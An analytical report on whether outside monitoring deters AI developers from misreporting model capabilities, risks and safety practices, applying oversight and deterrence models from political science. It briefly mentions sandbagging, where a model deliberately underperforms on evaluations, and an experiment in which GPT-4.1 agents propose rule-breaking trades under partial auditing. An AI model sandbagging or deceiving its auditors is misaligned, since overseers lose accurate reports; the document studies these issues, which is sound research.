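# Whether outside monitoring deters AI developers from misreporting or only exposes it

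## What AI developers report, who checks it, and how deterrence differs from exposure

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish claims about how well their models perform, what harm the models could help someone do, and what precautions the company takes. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, mostly without any means of checking them. In this report, a monitor is anyone outside the company who tries to check them. Rival companies rerun tests, watchdog groups compare a company's conduct with its promises, journalists find sources, and auditors and independent evaluators examine models and documents.

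Misreporting means giving outsiders a false or misleading picture of a model's capabilities, its risks or the company's safety practices, by statement or by omission. Monitoring can deter misreporting when a developer holds back a false report because it expects to be caught and to lose more than it gains. It can also expose misreporting by revealing a false report after the developer has made it. The difference matters because a false claim can win contracts and investment before a correction appears. Developers may also respond to scrutiny by making promises too vague to break, or by publishing less.

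### Reporting channels

The most familiar form of reporting is the benchmark score, a model's result on a standard set of questions or tasks, which developers publish in launch announcements. Outsiders can often run the same test on the released model, so these scores are among the easier claims to check.

Developers also publish a system card with a major model, reporting its tests and safeguards. Models that anyone can download usually come with a shorter equivalent, the model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They found cards for 498 but safety-specific fields for only 376. The safety sections often gave only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no test procedure or record of observed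 failures. A monitor can hardly check such a warning, because almost nothing would show it to be false.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. Unlike system cards, frameworks make claims about future conduct. In an early version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promised to release key evaluation materials, with sensitive details removed. The rewritten policy of February 2026 adds periodic Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk and cover some models that only its staff use.

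Developers also report to governments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Besides notices when something has gone wrong, California's SB 53 calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. State officials' November 2026 proposals, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would widen incident reporting and make independent testing compulsory.

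Companies that sell shares to the public also report through securities filings. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the US regulator in June, so officials could read it months before the public version appeared in October. Of its 335 pages, 93 concern risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

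### Which way the incentives point

A developer may want different audiences to believe different things about the same model. Customers and investors pay for capability, so the developer is tempted to exaggerate it to them. But a high score on a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, can oblige the company to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, so it gains from a low score. Developers are tempted to exaggerate their safety practices to every audience, because nobody thinks better of a company for having weak ones.

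The clearest testimony about the second of these pressures comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published the day the new version came out, describes how the old policy had affected risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, for weapons or for automated AI research, would have required Anthropic to protect the model from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then except by pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to much the same effect.

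He said the result was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", along with pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

This is evidence of a motive, not a confession of misreporting. Karnofsky also has an interest in both statements being believed. He had pushed for the policy change for about a year and uses the pressure as an argument for it, while the denial protects the company's earlier reports. Outsiders can't verify either statement. Still, the pressure is awkward for an employee to admit, and Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one brought heavy burdens. Karnofsky concludes that a company can write honest risk reports more easily when it has not attached excessive penalties to unwelcome findings.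 If he is right, reducing those penalties can achieve some of what harsher penalties for false reports would.

Developers do not always give in to this incentive. Anthropic switched on its third tier of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Later that year *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, after denying it only months earlier. This fits Karnofsky's account reasonably well, since he regards the third-tier safeguards as demanding but achievable. The pressure he describes concerned thresholds whose safeguards Anthropic had no realistic way of meeting.

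Claims about safety practices are harder to assess. The same post notes that xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, and calls this very implausible. xAI gave no justification for the claim, but an outside blogger cannot inspect its security, so both judgements are unsupported.

Securities filings give a company mixed incentives. It wants to sell shares, but the law requires it to disclose risks, and investors who lose money may sue over a danger it left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the filing acknowledges possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both accounts can be true, because a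 filing can list many risks and still play down the worst ones.

### What monitors gain from a finding

Rivals have the technical skill to test a competitor's claims, and they stand to win its customers if the claims fail. But they also have a reason to hold back, because exposing a competitor may hurt them too. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

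Watchdog groups gain attention, donations and influence over policy. The Midas Project, for example, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher draws on that work in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, using alleged failures at four companies to argue for binding standards. The findings may well be right, but a finding that every company had complied would have supported the argument less. Journalists want new, exclusive stories, and they rarely get one by confirming a company's claims.

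Auditors and independent evaluators are in a different position because they can be paid, or get access for their research, whatever they find. They benefit from a reputation for catching problems, and also from being invited back. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists evaluations it has done, some in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes testing by developers and their contractors from third-party testing, which it values for being free of commercial and contractual ties. But even third parties need the developer's permission for access.

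The detection probability, the chance that a given false report comes to light, is unlikely to be the same for every claim, because monitors look where a finding would benefit them. A dramatic claim by a famous company will probably attract several checks, while a dull paragraph on access controls may attract none.

### Strategy, error and disagreement over method

Misreporting is strategic when a company chooses it for its own benefit. Many wrong or doubtful reports have other causes, and outsiders find it hard to tell which ones are strategic.

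Much of the difficulty concerns elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an earlier post on AI Lab Watch, gives the example of Meta, which had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities based on weak tests. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The post accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was unsound. Weak elicitation benefits a company that wants a low score, but a hurried team can also produce it by accident.

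Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it at about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts at each task. Neither figure is false, since they measure different things. DeepMind made the revision itself, and the new score made its model look more capable of something worrying, so the episode looks more like a dispute over method than a deception.

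Sometimes there is no clear truth to misreport. When Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it said that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", with some models clearly approaching a threshold but not definitely crossing it. A developer can also report a false result in good faith because the model deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises companies to account for sandbagging before they argue that a model lacks a capability.

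Several kinds of evidence would help to separate strategy from the rest:

- Honest errors should fall on both sides. If a company's errors regularly favour it, and especially if it elicits hard for sales benchmarks and weakly for danger tests on the same model, accident becomes a poor explanation.
- Changes of method mean more when they come after the company has seen the results. A threshold and a scoring rule published beforehand leave less room for this.
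- Scores may bunch just inside a limit. Gallagher reports that xAI set a 50% ceiling on a test of lying and later released a model at 49%. One such score proves nothing, but a dozen would be hard to put down to luck.
- Internal records can show what staff knew when they wrote the report. This is the best evidence and the rarest. Public information seldom reveals whether "negative findings were softened or withheld", as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe in their case for audits with access to non-public material.

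One complication with the first test is that errors can lean in the company's favour without anyone deciding to mislead, if people settle each close call in a slightly convenient way. If the pressure Karnofsky describes has any effect, it presumably works like this. Monitoring might still reduce such errors, since people who expect a check tend to take more care over close calls.

### Why counting exposures does not settle the question

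It is tempting to judge monitoring by the number of scandals. The trouble is that the number depends on two unknowns. On average,

exposures = misreports × detection probability.

Suppose developers make 20 false reports in a year and monitors expose 25% of them, or 5. If developers made only 10 and monitors exposed 50%, the number exposed would still be 5. There would be half as much misreporting in the second case, but a newspaper reader who saw only the exposed reports could not tell the two cases apart.

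Better monitoring can deter misreporting and still make the record look worse, because the number of exposed misreports can rise. If detection rises from 25% to 50% and misreports fall from 20 to 15, expected exposures rise from 5 to 7.5. If M(p) is the number of misreports at detection probability p, expected exposures are E = p·M(p). Then dE/dp = M + p·M′(p), which is negative only when −p·M′(p)/M is greater than 1. For small changes, this means exposures fall only if misreports drop by a larger percentage than detection rises. In the example, where detection doubles, misreports would have to fall by more than half.

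Chance adds to the problem when the numbers are this small. With 20 misreports, each caught independently with probability 25%, anything from 2 to 8 exposures would be unsurprising. Real tallies also include reports made a year or two earlier and accusations that turn out to be errors or disputes over method. A tally of zero is no easier to interpret, because it could mean that companies were honest, that nobody was monitoring them, or that they published nothing checkable.

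Two monitors working separately could give a rough estimate of how many false reports both had missed. If one finds 8 false reports, another finds 6, and 3 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 3, or 16. The monitors found 11 between them, so they missed an estimated 5. This assumes the searches are independent. If the monitors follow each other's leads, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

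### What would count as evidence of deterrence

Better evidence comes from the accuracy of the reports themselves. Three patterns would support deterrence:

- Reports become more accurate after developers learn that monitoring is coming and before monitors have caught anyone.
- Monitored companies report more accurately than similar companies without monitoring. It matters who decides which companies get monitored. California's auditor laws of 2026 leave audits optional, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, so the companies that buy one may be those with the least to hide. Random selection would avoid this, and a legal cut-off might come close.
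- Within a single company, claims that outsiders can test are more accurate than claims they can't.

Each comparison needs the same thorough check on both sides, or the result will partly reflect differences in the probability of detection. It also needs a count of the companies' claims, since accuracy can improve simply because they have stopped making specific ones.

There is little evidence on whether outside monitoring deters misreporting. Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its safety documentation, which is weak evidence against the idea that public attention alone disciplines developers. However, their measure counts safety-related keywords and does not test whether the statements are true. Karnofsky gives more direct evidence of deterrence. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, colleagues who were considering a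 change to them would often point out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk. In his account, the expectation of having to explain a change affected conduct before any outsider complained, as deterrence requires. But the conduct was the upkeep of safeguards rather than accurate reporting, and Karnofsky is an advocate of such reports.

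## Models of monitors who have interests of their own

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the US Congress for decades. Government agencies know far more about their own work than legislators do, and they supply much of the information legislators use to judge them. Congress has little time to check that information. The firms an agency regulates and the people it serves often do have time, but they have a stake in the outcome. Much of this research examines when an overseer can rely on these interested parties and how their presence changes what the agency does.

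### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of overseeing an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect the agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for outside parties to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms is the rational choice for Congress, even if it may look like giving up control. Interested parties do the watching, and legislators can spend their time where someone has already found trouble. The prospect of complaints may also deter an agency from misbehaving.

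All this depends on whether legislators can believe the complaints. A firm that dislikes a rule has reason to call it harmful even when it isn't.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994) took up this difficulty in *Learning from Oversight*. Earlier scholars had assumed either that legislators could control an expert agency or that they couldn't, and Lupia and McCubbins derived the conditions under which they can. In a version of the model from a companion article, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), a legislator must choose between the existing policy and an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informed outsider tells her that the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy, but he may be lying. With probability v, a separate source reveals the truth, and if he lied, he incurs a penalty t. She can also pay to investigate for herself.

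Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help her learn from the outsider:

- He faces a penalty for lying.
- Someone with inside knowledge has taken a visible and costly action. If proposing a new policy is expensive, for example, the agency must want a change large enough to be worth the expense.
- He probably wants the same outcome as she does.
- Someone else may verify what he says.

Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing she learns nothing.

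In this model, a fixed penalty stops small lies before large ones. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the legislator's ideal is 0.4 and the existing policy is 0.6. Let t be 0.25 and v be 0.2, so that the expected penalty for lying is 0.05. A proposal of 0.63 would be worse for the legislator than the existing policy. The outsider could gain at most 0.03 by calling it better, because that is the distance between the two policies, and this is less than the expected penalty. So when he calls a proposal better, she can rule out at least everything between 0.6 and 0.65. She can't rule out 0.9, because he might gain more than 0.05 from a lie that large. How large the penalty must be to stop the larger lies is a question for the models of deterrence.

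Legislators can also create a verifier by encouraging adversaries to compete. An outsider who values his reputation will be careful if an opponent wants to damage it. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed parties, so it is less promising for an obscure claim that only one outsider has checked. Legislators could instead choose an outsider who seems to share their aims, but this is risky because people they trust can mislead them.

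### Concessions without an alarm

Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, modelled lobby groups that report to Congress on an agency's proposals. They found that a group can win concessions merely by threatening to raise an alarm, and that agencies often moderate a proposal to get a group's support. They also found that groups endorse proposals truthfully even with no explicit penalty for lying. When several groups lobby at once, legislators can learn from where the line falls between supporters and opponents, especially from which moderate groups support the agency.

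This result is more hopeful than a cynic about lobbyists would expect. But an agency that fears an alarm has reason to make concessions to the group that can sound it, and those concessions serve Congress only to the extent that the group wants what Congress wants.

A more recent model shows that an observer might see little of this pressure. In *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran 2025), an industry can lobby against an agency's proposed rule. If Congress leaves the agency enough discretion, the final strength of regulation is x − β/(2α), where x is the strength the agency would choose, β measures the burden that lobbying places on the agency, and α measures the industry's cost of lobbying. If β is at least 2αx, the agency proposes no regulation, which is what the industry wants, and the industry does not lobby. Someone who measured the industry's influence by its lobbying would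 conclude that it had none. This is one more reason to distrust a count of public complaints about AI companies.

### Agencies that mislead their overseers

Those models concern policy. Others deal with agencies that misreport, which is closer to the problem with AI developers.

Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985), in *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, modelled budget requests. In their model, under some plausible conditions, an agency understates the benefits of its programmes and overstates their costs. Politicians expect this and set up monitoring to counter it. Even imperfect monitoring reduces the deception, and if the head of the agency is risk-averse, the legislature can reduce it further by making the penalty harder to predict. An AI company that believes it must win a race or fail may not be risk-averse, and making the penalty unpredictable would then have less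 effect.

Banks and Weingast (1992), in *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, assume that agencies know more than their overseers and can exploit this, and that politicians foresee the problem when they design the agencies. Interest groups matter because they can tell politicians how an agency is performing. Banks and Weingast show that a major consequence of this foresight is that agencies serve organised interest groups. People who are hard to organise would presumably do less well, and the future victims of an AI accident are among the hardest to organise.

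Some evidence supports this model and, unusually for this literature, it concerns the content of official statements. *A Test of the Political Control of Bureaucracies Under Asymmetric Information* (Whitford 2008) restates the argument that an agency may exaggerate or play down a public problem when auditing the agency would cost too much, but is less likely to do so if cheap monitoring is available and interest groups can watch its choices. Whitford tested this on state environmental agencies' statements about the importance of hazardous waste problems, and the results supported the hypothesis. A company assessing the dangers of its own model is in a similar position. However, interest groups were not randomly assigned to states, and states with strong environmental groups may differ in other ways that also affect what their agencies say.

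### One-sided complaints and false alarms

The optimistic results depend on monitors whose bias does limited harm, and two further lines of work show how a bias can do more.

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, points out that clients complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit, such as a medical procedure or a green card, but not when they wrongly receive one. Supervisors who rely on complaints will therefore miss wrongful approvals, and officials will learn that saying yes keeps them out of trouble. Prendergast cites the US tax authority as one example, where press reports described a sharp fall in investigations after Congress began scrutinizing the agency more closely.

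The set-up of the model shows when an official gives in. Suppose her evidence favours refusal and is right with probability q. An investigation always finds the truth, and she pays a penalty if it proves her wrong. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − q. The client then complains, and supervisors investigate with probability r₁. If she says yes, she is wrong with probability q, but nobody complains and supervisors investigate with a lower probability, r₀. She will refuse honestly only if

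(1 − q) × r₁ ≤ q × r₀.

Suppose an official's evidence is right 80% of the time, and supervisors investigate 60% of complaints and 10% of cases without one. She has a 12% chance of a penalty if she refuses the client and an 8% chance if she agrees, so she agrees even though she thinks the client probably should not have the benefit. Supervisors could restore her honesty by investigating no more than 40% of complaints, or at least 15% of cases without one. Prendergast finds that a bureaucracy should do some of both. It will then ignore some legitimate complaints and make checks that look unnecessary, so it will seem badly run from the outside.

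Complaints do not always have this effect. In an earlier paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), Prendergast found that feedback improves decisions when the people giving it want what the overseer wants, but can do harm when they don't.

The other warning comes from a model of the courts. A US appeals panel usually has three judges, and the Supreme Court can't easily tell when a panel has departed from the Court's doctrine. A judge on the panel can act as a whistleblower by dissenting. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014) found that these signals are most informative when they are rare. The presence of a whistleblower can increase compliance, but past a certain point more whistleblowing reduces it.

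A judge who dissents too often can lead a higher court to ignore even serious departures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one judge dissents only over serious departures, 10 times a year, so every dissent is worth reviewing. Another judge, with extreme views, dissents over those 10 and over 40 trivial ones, so only 20% of the dissents concern anything serious. If a review is worth the effort only when the chance of a serious departure exceeds 25%, the higher court will ignore all 50 dissents, and the panel can commit the serious departures without being reviewed.

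Extreme views are only part of the explanation. Beim and colleagues find that even a "perfect ally", a whistleblower with exactly the higher court's preferences, sounds the alarm too often, presumably because the ally doesn't have to do the reviewing. A watchdog group that agreed with a regulator about everything could therefore still send it too many complaints.

Courts seem to take account of who is dissenting. *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely* (Beim, 2015) reports that dissents from ideological allies more often lead to en banc review, a rare rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. This helps explain which dissents get a response, but it leaves open whether panels comply more because of them.

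### Neutral parties, challengers and activists

*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) combines several of these ideas in a simple model of elections. The model separates two effects of monitoring that are easy to confuse, which are how much voters learn about a politician and whether the politician makes better decisions because someone is watching.

An incumbent must choose between action 1 and action 0, which are equally likely to be the right one. A highly competent incumbent always knows which is right, while a less competent one has evidence that is right with probability q, between 50% and 100%. Voters want the right action and a competent incumbent. The incumbent wants to win re-election and so wants to look competent. Voters see neither the action nor its result. With no monitor, the incumbent gains nothing by ignoring her evidence, and she will follow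 it if she cares even slightly about voters.

Cameron and Gordon then add a monitor, who sometimes finds evidence of whether the action was right. The monitor can be a neutral party who shares the voters' interests, a challenger who wants the incumbent's job, or an activist who wants action 0 whatever the facts.

When monitors' claims are cheap talk, meaning that voters can't verify them, voters can believe the neutral party. But the challenger will always claim that the incumbent blundered, and the activist will always defend action 0, so voters learn nothing from either and the incumbent can ignore both.

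This changes with hard information, which voters can easily verify. The neutral party then passes on everything, while a challenger publishes all the bad news and hides the good. The challenger's reporting seems to impose strong discipline, and it does not harm a competent incumbent, because she never makes a mistake for the challenger to find.

The less competent incumbent has a problem if mistakes are easier to prove after one action than after the other. Let π₁ be the chance that the challenger gets evidence when the incumbent takes action 1, and π₀ the chance when the incumbent takes action 0. Suppose the incumbent's own evidence favours action 1.

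- If she takes action 1, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the chance of damaging news is (1 − q)π₁.
- If she takes action 0, she is wrong with probability q, and the chance of damaging news is qπ₀.

Damaging news proves that she is not competent, since a competent incumbent is never wrong. Silence is always better for her. She therefore takes whichever action is less likely to produce such news, and she goes against her own evidence when (1 − q)π₁ > qπ₀. Dividing both sides by (1 − q)π₀ gives

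π₁/π₀ > q/(1 − q).

With q = 0.7, the threshold is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Suppose her evidence favors action 1, and the challenger would get evidence of a mistake 60% of the time if action 1 is wrong and 20% of the time if action 0 is wrong. The ratio is then 3, which is above the threshold. Action 1 carries an 18% chance of damaging news and action 0 a 14% chance, so she takes action 0, even though she believes it has only a 30% chance of being right. The threshold rises with the quality of her evidence. The ratio would have to exceed 9 at q = 0.9, but only about 1.22 at q = 0.55.

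With the same figures, damaging news can become rarer while mistakes become more common, so exposures alone are an unreliable measure of monitoring. An incumbent who always followed her evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, and the challenger would have damaging news about her 12% of the time. An incumbent who always took action 0 would be wrong 50% of the time, but the challenger would have damaging news about her only 10% of the time.

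The official in Prendergast's model faces almost the same calculation and is also tempted when r₁/r₀ exceeds q/(1 − q). In both models the problem arises because one of two opposite errors is more likely to be caught than the other, so more monitoring of the error that is already easier to catch makes the problem worse.

Cameron and Gordon illustrate this with US criminal justice. Crime fell markedly from 1990 to 2010, yet governments adopted ever harsher policies. Cameron and Gordon argue that this happened because news organisations could readily find the victim of a released offender, while the harm done by excessive punishment made less dramatic stories. Phone cameras later produced hard evidence of police violence, which gave officials reason to fear being too harsh as well. The two acknowledge that other factors were clearly at work, so the case is more an illustration than a test.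 It does suggest that one remedy is to make the neglected error easier to prove.

### Why an activist can distort behaviour without publishing bad news

An activist with hard information has a more reliable effect than a challenger does. He wants action 0 and doesn't care who holds office. He can publish good news when the incumbent takes action 0 and turns out to be right, bad news when she takes action 1 and turns out to be wrong, and nothing otherwise.

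A less competent incumbent may have evidence that favours action 1. If she follows it, the activist will either publish bad news about her or stay silent. If she takes action 0, he will either publish good news or stay silent, because he hides any mistake. Action 0 is better for her at any value of q, π₁ or π₀, so in equilibrium she never takes action 1. Competent incumbents do take action 1, but only when it is right. The activist therefore never has bad news to publish, yet less competent incumbents still do what he wants.

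An observer who saw no accusations would be wrong to conclude that the activist had no influence or that incumbents were performing well. Voters do benefit from the activist's occasional good news, which helps them pick better incumbents. Cameron and Gordon can't say in general whether this benefit outweighs the worse decisions, and they reach the same conclusion about the challenger.

Incumbents also promote themselves. If an incumbent can publish hard evidence of her successes, she supplies the good news and the challenger supplies the bad, much as defence and prosecution do in a trial. Self-promotion helps less against an activist, because when the incumbent wrongly takes action 0, both want to hide the mistake. The incumbent is more tempted to give in to the activist if her own evidence is poor, or if voters already think well of her, because good news then adds little to her reputation.

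Cameron and Gordon summarise their results in a table of revelation (how much of the available evidence reaches voters) and distortion (whether the incumbent sometimes acts against her own evidence).

| Monitor | Cheap talk | Hard information | Hard information with self-promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Full revelation, no distortion | Full revelation, no distortion | Full revelation, no distortion |
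| Challenger | No revelation, no distortion | Partial revelation, distortion sometimes | Full revelation, no distortion |
| Activist | No revelation, no distortion | Partial revelation, distortion always | Partial revelation, distortion sometimes |

Some of the "no distortion" entries look too strong. Cameron and Gordon reason that under a neutral monitor the less competent incumbent avoids bad news by following her evidence, but by their own condition this fails when π₁/π₀ is above the threshold. She also stands to gain from good news, and whether that gain is enough depends on her reputation.

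This example uses the earlier figures, q = 0.7, π₁ = 60% and π₀ = 20%, and assumes that the incumbent's chance of re-election rises in proportion to the probability voters give to her being competent. If that probability starts at 50%, good news raises it to about 59% and bad news cuts it to zero. She averages 44.7% if she follows her evidence and 43.5% if she ignores it, so she follows it. If the probability starts at 90%, good news can only raise it to about 93%, and she averages 75.0% by following her evidence and 77.6% by ignoring it. An incumbent with a very good reputation would therefore play safe by ignoring her evidence, even under a perfectly neutral monitor. The same is true under a challenger combined with self-promotion, because voters then receive the same news as they would from a neutral monitor.

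### Rival developers as challengers, watchdogs as activists

Cameron and Gordon discuss only politics, so applying their model to AI companies is an interpretation. In this interpretation, the incumbent is a developer, the voters are its customers, investors and regulators, the challenger is a rival developer, and the activist is a watchdog group. The action can be any judgement the company makes on incomplete evidence, such as whether a new AI model has a dangerous capability.

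One of the two possible errors in that judgement is easier to prove than the other. If a company wrongly says that its model can't help make a weapon, an outsider can refute it with one good demonstration, but if it wrongly says that the model might be able to, a critic would have to show that no amount of effort could draw the capability out. Suppose the chances of proof are 60% and 10%. Their ratio is 6, far above the threshold of 2.33, so a company whose tests are right 70% of the time would call the model dangerous even when its tests pointed the other way.

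That would also be misreporting, though in the cautious direction. It would work against the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to declare such capabilities absent. Because the model leaves out the cost of safeguards, it can't show which pressure is stronger. In 2025, four leading developers began to say that their models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Fear of refutation may have played a part, but so may improvements in the models.

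The analogy is limited because the incumbent in the model makes decisions but never lies about what she knows. She is more like a company making close calls than one that publishes a figure it knows to be false.

Rival companies are only partly like challengers in an election. An election has one winner, so whatever hurts the incumbent helps the challenger. A customer who loses faith in one AI company may go to any of several others, or buy from none of them. Suppose an exposure costs a company $100 million in business, of which $40 million goes to the rival that exposed it. If the scandal also costs the rival $50 million by frightening its own customers or bringing in regulation, the rival would have done better to keep quiet. Anthropic's warning to investors about damage to the whole industry suggests that companies consider this possibility.

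Rivals can also retaliate. Suppose exposing a competitor brings a one-time gain g, and the competitor's retaliation costs c in every later period. If a company values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, it will not expose the competitor when cδ/(1 − δ) > g. With δ = 0.9, the gain would have to be more than nine times the cost of one period of retaliation for exposure to be worthwhile. Companies that have all made generous claims about themselves could settle into not exposing each other without discussing it.

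These objections are stronger for safety claims than for performance claims. If a rival shows that a competitor's coding score is inflated, customers may switch and few people will call for new laws. But the rival may share faults such as weak protection against theft or an inadequate test for biological risk, and publicising them invites questions about the whole industry. Rivals are therefore probably much less willing to challenge safety claims than performance claims. Actual disputes between developers provide a partial test of this prediction.

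Watchdogs also fit the model only partly. The model's activist praises an incumbent who does what the activist wants and gets it right. A group that wants companies to be cautious might do the same, publicising false assurances of safety and ignoring false alarms. But a group campaigning for binding rules gains little from good news about any company, so it behaves more like a challenger to the whole industry. A company can win over the first kind of group by being cautious but may be unable to satisfy the second.

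Both kinds of monitor matter only if they have hard information. A dated policy document that contradicts a later one is hard, because anyone can compare the two. An anonymous account of a rushed safety test is closer to an unsupported claim until someone confirms it, so Cameron and Gordon stress the value of trusted fact-checkers. The company's good news must also be hard, which is a serious obstacle to relying on self-promotion as the cure. If a developer publishes a list of its security measures but outsiders can't inspect them, only the bad news is hard, and the company is back in the case where a challenger distorts its decisions.

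AI developers also face a more varied audience than the one in the model, which represents voters as a single rational person who allows for each monitor's motives. Cameron and Gordon concede that if voters don't process information this way, "all bets are off". Customers, investors and regulators want different things from a developer and know different amounts about its critics, so the same accusation could ruin the developer's reputation with one audience and go unnoticed by another.

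Cameron and Gordon also suggest that a wide range of interest groups may come close to the neutral case, while a single dominant group gives the incumbent good reason to serve it. For AI, this would mean that watchdogs who fear dangerous models work better alongside critics who think the dangers are exaggerated. A company would then risk exposure for false alarms as well as false assurances, and each group would have a reason to publish evidence the other preferred to leave out.

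## Models of when the risk of exposure prevents a false report

A false report is more likely to be exposed when a company has more critics with hard evidence. Whether the company makes the report anyway depends on what it would gain, what it would lose if caught, and whether it could keep the gain.

### When honesty pays

Let V be the gain from a false report, L the loss if it is exposed, and p the probability of detection. An honest report brings neither the gain nor the loss, so its value is zero.

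Sometimes exposure cancels the gain, as when a customer learns the truth in time to withdraw from a contract. A company that misreports then gets V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Honesty is at least as good when (1 − p)V − pL ≤ 0, which rearranges to

p ≥ V/(V + L).

But the company may have spent the money, closed an investment round or overtaken a rival before anyone notices. If it keeps V whatever happens, honesty requires

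pL ≥ V.

Suppose a false claim about a model wins $100 million of business, and the only consequence of exposure is a fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation. If exposure cancels the gain, honesty is at least as profitable as lying only when the probability of detection, p, is at least 100/101, or about 99%. If the company keeps the gain, it still nets $99 million from lying even when detection is certain. The table shows how the required detection probability changes with the loss from exposure.

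| Total loss after exposure | Detection needed if exposure cancels the $100 million | Detection needed if the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99% | Impossible |
| $100 million | 50% | 100% |
| $333 million | 23% | 30% |
| $900 million | 10% | 11% |

If monitors catch 30% of false reports and the company keeps the gain, its total loss when caught has to reach about $333 million to deter it. A $1 million fine is almost none of that, so the rest would have to come from lost customers, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or a lower share price. If exposure cancelled the gain, a loss of $233 million would be enough. The difference is exactly the gain, V, so cancelling it deters as much as adding a $100 million penalty.

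The speed of exposure matters for the same reason. Suppose the $100 million arrives evenly over a year and exposure stops the rest of it. After four days the company has collected about $1.1 million, more than the fine. If exposure comes later than that, misreporting is profitable even when exposure is certain. The consequences of exposure and their timing therefore matter as much as its likelihood.

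False accusations make deterrence harder. If monitors also wrongly discredit a fraction f of honest reports, an honest company also risks the loss L, and the condition for deterring a company that keeps its gain becomes (p − f)L ≥ V. With p at 30% and f at 5%, the required loss rises from $333 million to $400 million. This could be a problem for claims about AI models, because monitors and companies often disagree about method.

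Legal scholars often use a different rule for penalties, in which the fine multiplied by the probability of detection equals the harm. FindLaw's reference text on law enforcement describes this rule and traces it to Bentham in 1789. If a false safety claim does $500 million of harm and the detection probability is 30%, the fine should be about $1.7 billion. The company will then misreport only if its gain exceeds the harm. The same text notes that people who dislike risk are easier to deter, so the fine can be lower for them.

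*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the condition for deterrence when detection cancels the gain, adds terms for the effort of writing each report, and tests it on language models. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader proposing deals, and another played a risk manager who audited 30% of them. When a bad deal gave the trader a gain of 2 and detection brought a loss of 1, lying would have been worthwhile at any detection probability below 67%, yet only 0.4% of the approved deals broke the rules. The rate was 0.2% when the gain was 1 and the loss 2, and zero when the loss was 4.

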